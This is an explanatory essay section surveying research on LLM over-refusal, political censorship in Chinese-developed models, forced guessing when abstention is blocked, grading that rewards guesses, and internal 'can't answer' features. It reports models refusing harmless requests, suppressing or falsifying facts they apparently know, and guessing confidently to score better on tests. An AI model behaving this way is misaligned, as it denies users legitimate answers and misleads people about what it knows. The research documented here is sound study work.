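A model that often refuses has fewer chances to be wrong. BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time and was completely inaccurate in 8.3 per cent of responses. If the 8.3 per cent is a share of all its responses, including refusals, about a fifth of the answers it gave were completely inaccurate. On the same assumption, about a third of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate.

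Pan and Xu describe three kinds of inaccurate answer:

- Some rejected the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a model replied that no official information identified him as one.
- Others avoided the main point. An answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking websites, and described lawful management of the internet.
- The rest were inventions. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

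All three answers are fluent, and the first two are easy to recognise as evasions. The third could result from censorship or from an ordinary error by a model with little information about Liu. Pan and Xu acknowledge that they can't distinguish these two causes with their measure.

A model that rarely refuses may still leave out important facts, and a test that counts only refusals can easily miss this. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in six languages. They found both refusals and selective omissions, but rarely together.

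Political over-refusal also goes beyond sensitive facts. Pan and Xu report that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese-developed models refused 42 per cent of anti-government requests that had little potential to mobilise people. Three of the models refused such requests even though they could classify this kind of criticism as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time.

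The problem also appears in American models. In tests run from Australia, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, examined ten commercial models from six companies (Fortune, 2026). American models sometimes acted as if authoritarian countries' speech restrictions applied to users elsewhere.

### Is it the veto or the training data?

A Chinese model might get a political question wrong because its developers trained it to avoid the truth, or because it learned from a censored internet where official accounts are common and others are scarce. A veto would explain the error only in the first case.

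Pan and Xu's comparisons suggest that training data don't fully explain the difference in refusals between Chinese and other models. Switching from Chinese to English prompts reduced refusals, but the gap between Chinese and other models remained much larger than the gap between languages. If training data were the whole explanation, the switch should have removed most of the difference. The difference also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions about China, which makes a general weakness in the models a less likely explanation. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and can't establish that regulation caused the censorship.

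In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen2.5 base model to reproduce the internal activity of its instruction-tuned version on harmless text. The two models then matched on other subjects too, but not on politically sensitive ones about China. The same procedure produced no such gap with Llama 2. This suggests that Qwen's post-training changed how the model handles those subjects, though the researchers say the result can't show that the change was deliberate. The difference in internal activity also doesn't show that the model's answers became less accurate.

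There is also evidence that the errors begin before chat training. In *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, Sanchez (2026) compared the probabilities that Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not gone through chat training, gave to true and state-approved statements on sensitive topics. The model gave a state-approved version the higher probability for 17 of 31 facts. It gave the true version the higher probability for eight of nine neutrally framed facts but only one of five provocatively framed ones.

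The test is small and somewhat harsh. In Sanchez's examples, a true statement had to score higher than the most likely of several false ones, so a model choosing at random would usually fail. The score also sums the log-probabilities of a statement's tokens, which tends to penalise longer statements. Even so, the results show that a model can favour official accounts before refusal training.

Missing knowledge can't explain all the errors. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on subjects such as Falun Gong and the Tiananmen protests. The models frequently gave false answers but sometimes answered the same questions correctly. Casademunt and colleagues infer that the models know the facts and that training suppresses them. The occasional correct answers do show that the models have the knowledge,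 but training data that contained both official and independent accounts could produce the same mixture of answers without any veto.

The evidence for a trained veto is therefore stronger for refusals than for false statements. Pan and Xu's comparisons by language and sensitivity mainly concern refusals, while Sanchez's results suggest that some preferences for false statements come from pretraining. Even where such a preference comes from post-training, developers may have taught the model an approved answer instead of penalising the true one.

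Sampling of low-probability outputs is a poor explanation for errors that a model makes repeatedly. On the questions that Casademunt and colleagues selected, false answers were common under ordinary sampling, so the model must have given them substantial probability. To find out how much the veto contributes, researchers would need to train copies of one model with and without the political examples, ask them the same questions, and count false answers and omissions as well as refusals.

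## What happens when the blocked output is "I don't know"?

Some of the models that gave false answers about Chinese politics evidently knew the true ones. But when a model doesn't know the answer, its best output may be abstention, or saying so. Blocking abstention threatens factual accuracy more directly than most vetoes do, because the model can then only guess.

Suppose someone asks who designed a small town's library. The model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.70, the likeliest name 0.05, and many other names the remaining 0.25. If a mask removes "I don't know", the decoder divides the surviving probabilities by 0.30, and the likeliest name rises to 0.17. This increase reflects no new information about the library, because the name's share of the probability on names is still one sixth.

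Even if that one-in-six probability is perfectly calibrated, the name will be wrong five times out of six. So the ban can do harm even when the model's low probabilities are reliable. The ban moves the distribution by only 1.7 bits, about half as much as at the peaked step in the earlier table, so a small divergence can still greatly reduce accuracy.

The rescaled probability can be even more misleading. If one name had a probability of 0.29 and all the others shared 0.01, the ban would raise that name to 0.97. The name would then look almost certain, although the model's most likely output before the ban was "I don't know".

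### How often are forced answers right?

A forced answer can still be better than chance, because a model may abstain when it has some idea of the answer. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes two Qwen models trained to answer questions from search results, and to reply "unknown" when the results were insufficient. When forced to answer the questions they had abstained from, Qwen2.5-7B got 12.9 per cent right and Qwen3-8B got 10.9 per cent, averaged over seven question sets. On questions they chose to answer, they scored 47.7 and 53.8 per cent.

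Nearly nine in ten forced answers were wrong, although the true figure may be a little lower because the scoring required an exact match. The models still had some useful information, because a random name or date would almost never be right.

Forced answers are more often right when there are only two options. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models true-or-false logic problems. When the prompt also offered "Unknown", the models chose it 34.5 per cent of the time. Without that option, they got about 66 per cent of the same problems right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Solving a third of the problems and guessing the rest would give about the same score.

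Models also seem to abstain on the questions for which they have the least information. *No Answer Needed* (2025) found that questions answered with "I don't know" ranked lower on an internal measure of confidence than questions a model tried to answer and got wrong.

### Required fields with no null value

Banning "I don't know" phrase by phrase is difficult because a model can write "I'm not sure" or "no record exists" instead. A strict format can block every version at once. Suppose a developer uses a model to turn old letters into JSON records, and the format requires the writer's year of birth as a whole number. If a letter doesn't give the year, the model might write "unknown" or null, JSON's marker for a missing value. But the mask that enforces the format allows only digits in that field, so the model has to supply a year. The database then stores this guess in the same form as a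 year taken from a letter.

This problem is separate from JSON's general effect on accuracy. Better sampling can't fix it because every valid record contains a year. Allowing null in the field would let the model abstain.

The experiment with the Qwen models comes close to testing this. The prompts with and without abstention asked for a short answer in the same marked slot and differed only in whether they told the model to write "unknown" if it couldn't find the answer. But the researchers changed the prompt instead of applying a mask, so the result doesn't show how a mask alone would affect accuracy.

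A model may still abstain if the format allows another way to do so. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often as they had chosen "Unknown". One model's output described the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". A model filling in a year of birth might similarly write 0 or 9999, which a person would probably recognise as a missing value but a program might not.

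### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that tests can discourage abstention without forbidding it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. In the library example, guessing the most likely name earns an average of 0.17 points.

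Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows this score for three values of p. Abstaining always scores zero. (The paper gives the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

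| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | p = 0.17 | p = 0.66 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.67 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.33 | −0.36 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.33 | −2.40 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty on those nine tests.

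A test's scoring affects a model when developers use it as a training reward or to choose which version to release. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, abstaining six times, answering wrongly once and answering correctly once. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 1/8. A training algorithm that compares each attempt with this average will discourage each abstention as strongly as the wrong answer.

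Kalai and colleagues also show that pretraining produces false answers before any grading, so incentives don't explain every guess. For example, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to invent at least 20 per cent of birthdays.

### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that training that rewards only correct answers can make models abstain less often. They used reinforcement learning to train four models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30 per cent of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and on 8 per cent afterwards. The other three models also abstained less, and Shi and colleagues call this decline the hallucination tax.

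In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive positive integers, and the rest average 35 7/17. In the original version, the list started with 1. With that detail removed, the problem has no unique answer, but a model trained in the standard way assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for abstaining on them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 85 per cent of the unanswerable word problems after this training. Its accuracy stayed at 72 per cent on MATH500 but was 85 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 90 after standard training. Both versions went through reinforcement learning, so the difference between them suggests that the tax comes from what the training rewarded.

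The mixed training also made the model abstain on 99 per cent of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although all its training problems were in maths. The model may have learned to recognise questions without answers, or it may have learned to abstain on most factual questions, including easy ones. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations because all their answerable questions were in maths.

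*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

### Do models abstain when they should?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions that included over 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some had false premises or no known answer. Others left out a necessary detail. For example, a question about how much medicine to give a dog included the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

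Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason made them worse, reducing abstention by 24 per cent on average in two comparisons between a reasoning model and the model it was built from. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but left it out of their final answers. Letting one of the models reason at greater length made it more accurate on answerable problems but didn't improve its abstention, which declined on one of the sets.

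The pattern fits the hallucination tax but is only a partial test of it, because both reasoning models learned from written examples of reasoning, so their training differed from the training in Shi and colleagues' experiment. More direct evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The model abstained less often after the stage that used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

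Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) took multiple-choice questions that models could reliably answer and removed the right option. The prompt allowed for the possibility that no option was valid and set a penalty for choosing an invalid one. GPT-5-mini still chose a wrong option 12.8 per cent of the time and Gemini-3.0-Flash 9.1 per cent, compared with 45.5 per cent for the older and smaller GPT-4.1-nano. The stronger models available in late 2026 may do better.

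Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested Kalai and colleagues' proposal on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the prompt stated the scoring rule and a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20 per cent of questions. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

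So in these small models, abstention depended far more on whether the prompt explicitly offered it than on how heavily a mistake would be penalized. Moon reports that four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested in 2026 did abstain more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they would still have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### A default "can't answer" signal

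In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined how abstention works inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They approximated part of the model with a simpler one built from features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They tested their explanations by strengthening or weakening these features in the original model.

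When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of a sports figure with that name. Lindsey and colleagues traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks a question. When the question was about Michael Jordan, the familiar name activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" ones, and the model answered "Basketball".

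To test this account, the researchers artificially strengthened the "known answer" features when the model was asked about Batkin. This suppressed the "can't answer" signal. The model still had no information about Batkin, but instead of abstaining it named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

The same thing can happen without intervention if a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer.

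This evidence has several limits. The interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model abstain in the Jordan example. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. The experiment also suppressed the signal itself. A mask blocks only the words, so the "can't answer" features could stay active and lead the model to hedge later in its reply.

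Other models also contain a signal that a question is unanswerable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could register internally that a problem had no solution and still fail to abstain. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues compared, across ten open models, the scores of tokens that would begin an answer with those of tokens that would begin an abstention. The models favoured an answer on 27 per cent of unanswerable questions. Components that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstention acted later and were often too weak to overcome them. Models can therefore guess even when no rule blocks abstention.

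### Can a model abstain too much?

Encouraging models to abstain can also make them withhold correct answers, much as safety training can make them refuse harmless requests. In Ling and colleagues' experiment, adding "Unknown" as an option on the true-or-false problems lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 points. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on one set fell from 61.9 to 23.2 per cent. Adding the option made little difference on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

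Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could solve many of the problems they abstained from. The 66 per cent accuracy on forced answers supports this but also suggests that many of those answers were guesses. A separate program that read the models' reasoning found the right conclusion in 40.6 per cent of these cases and a wrong one in 37.4 per cent. This is weak evidence that the models usually had the answer.

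Whether abstaining was a mistake depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, forcing the true-or-false answers would gain 0.32 points per question, as the table above shows, but with a penalty of 3 it would lose 0.36. The Qwen models' forced answers would lose about 0.75 points per question even at a penalty of 1, so abstaining was usually the better choice on those questions.

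Moon's results are a clearer case of overshooting. The models answered 35 to 61 per cent of the questions correctly when told never to abstain, so they must have withheld many correct answers under the instruction that made them abstain 91 per cent of the time.

One alternative is to have the model always answer and use separate software to control whether the answer is shown. Moon asked each model, in a new chat, whether its answer was correct, then used questions with known answers to convert its response into a probability of being right. The software showed an answer only if this probability exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this scored better than telling the model to answer or abstain, but Moon had based the conversion on the test questions. When Moon based it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another collection of factual questions, at a threshold of 0.75 the method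 scored worse than the instruction.
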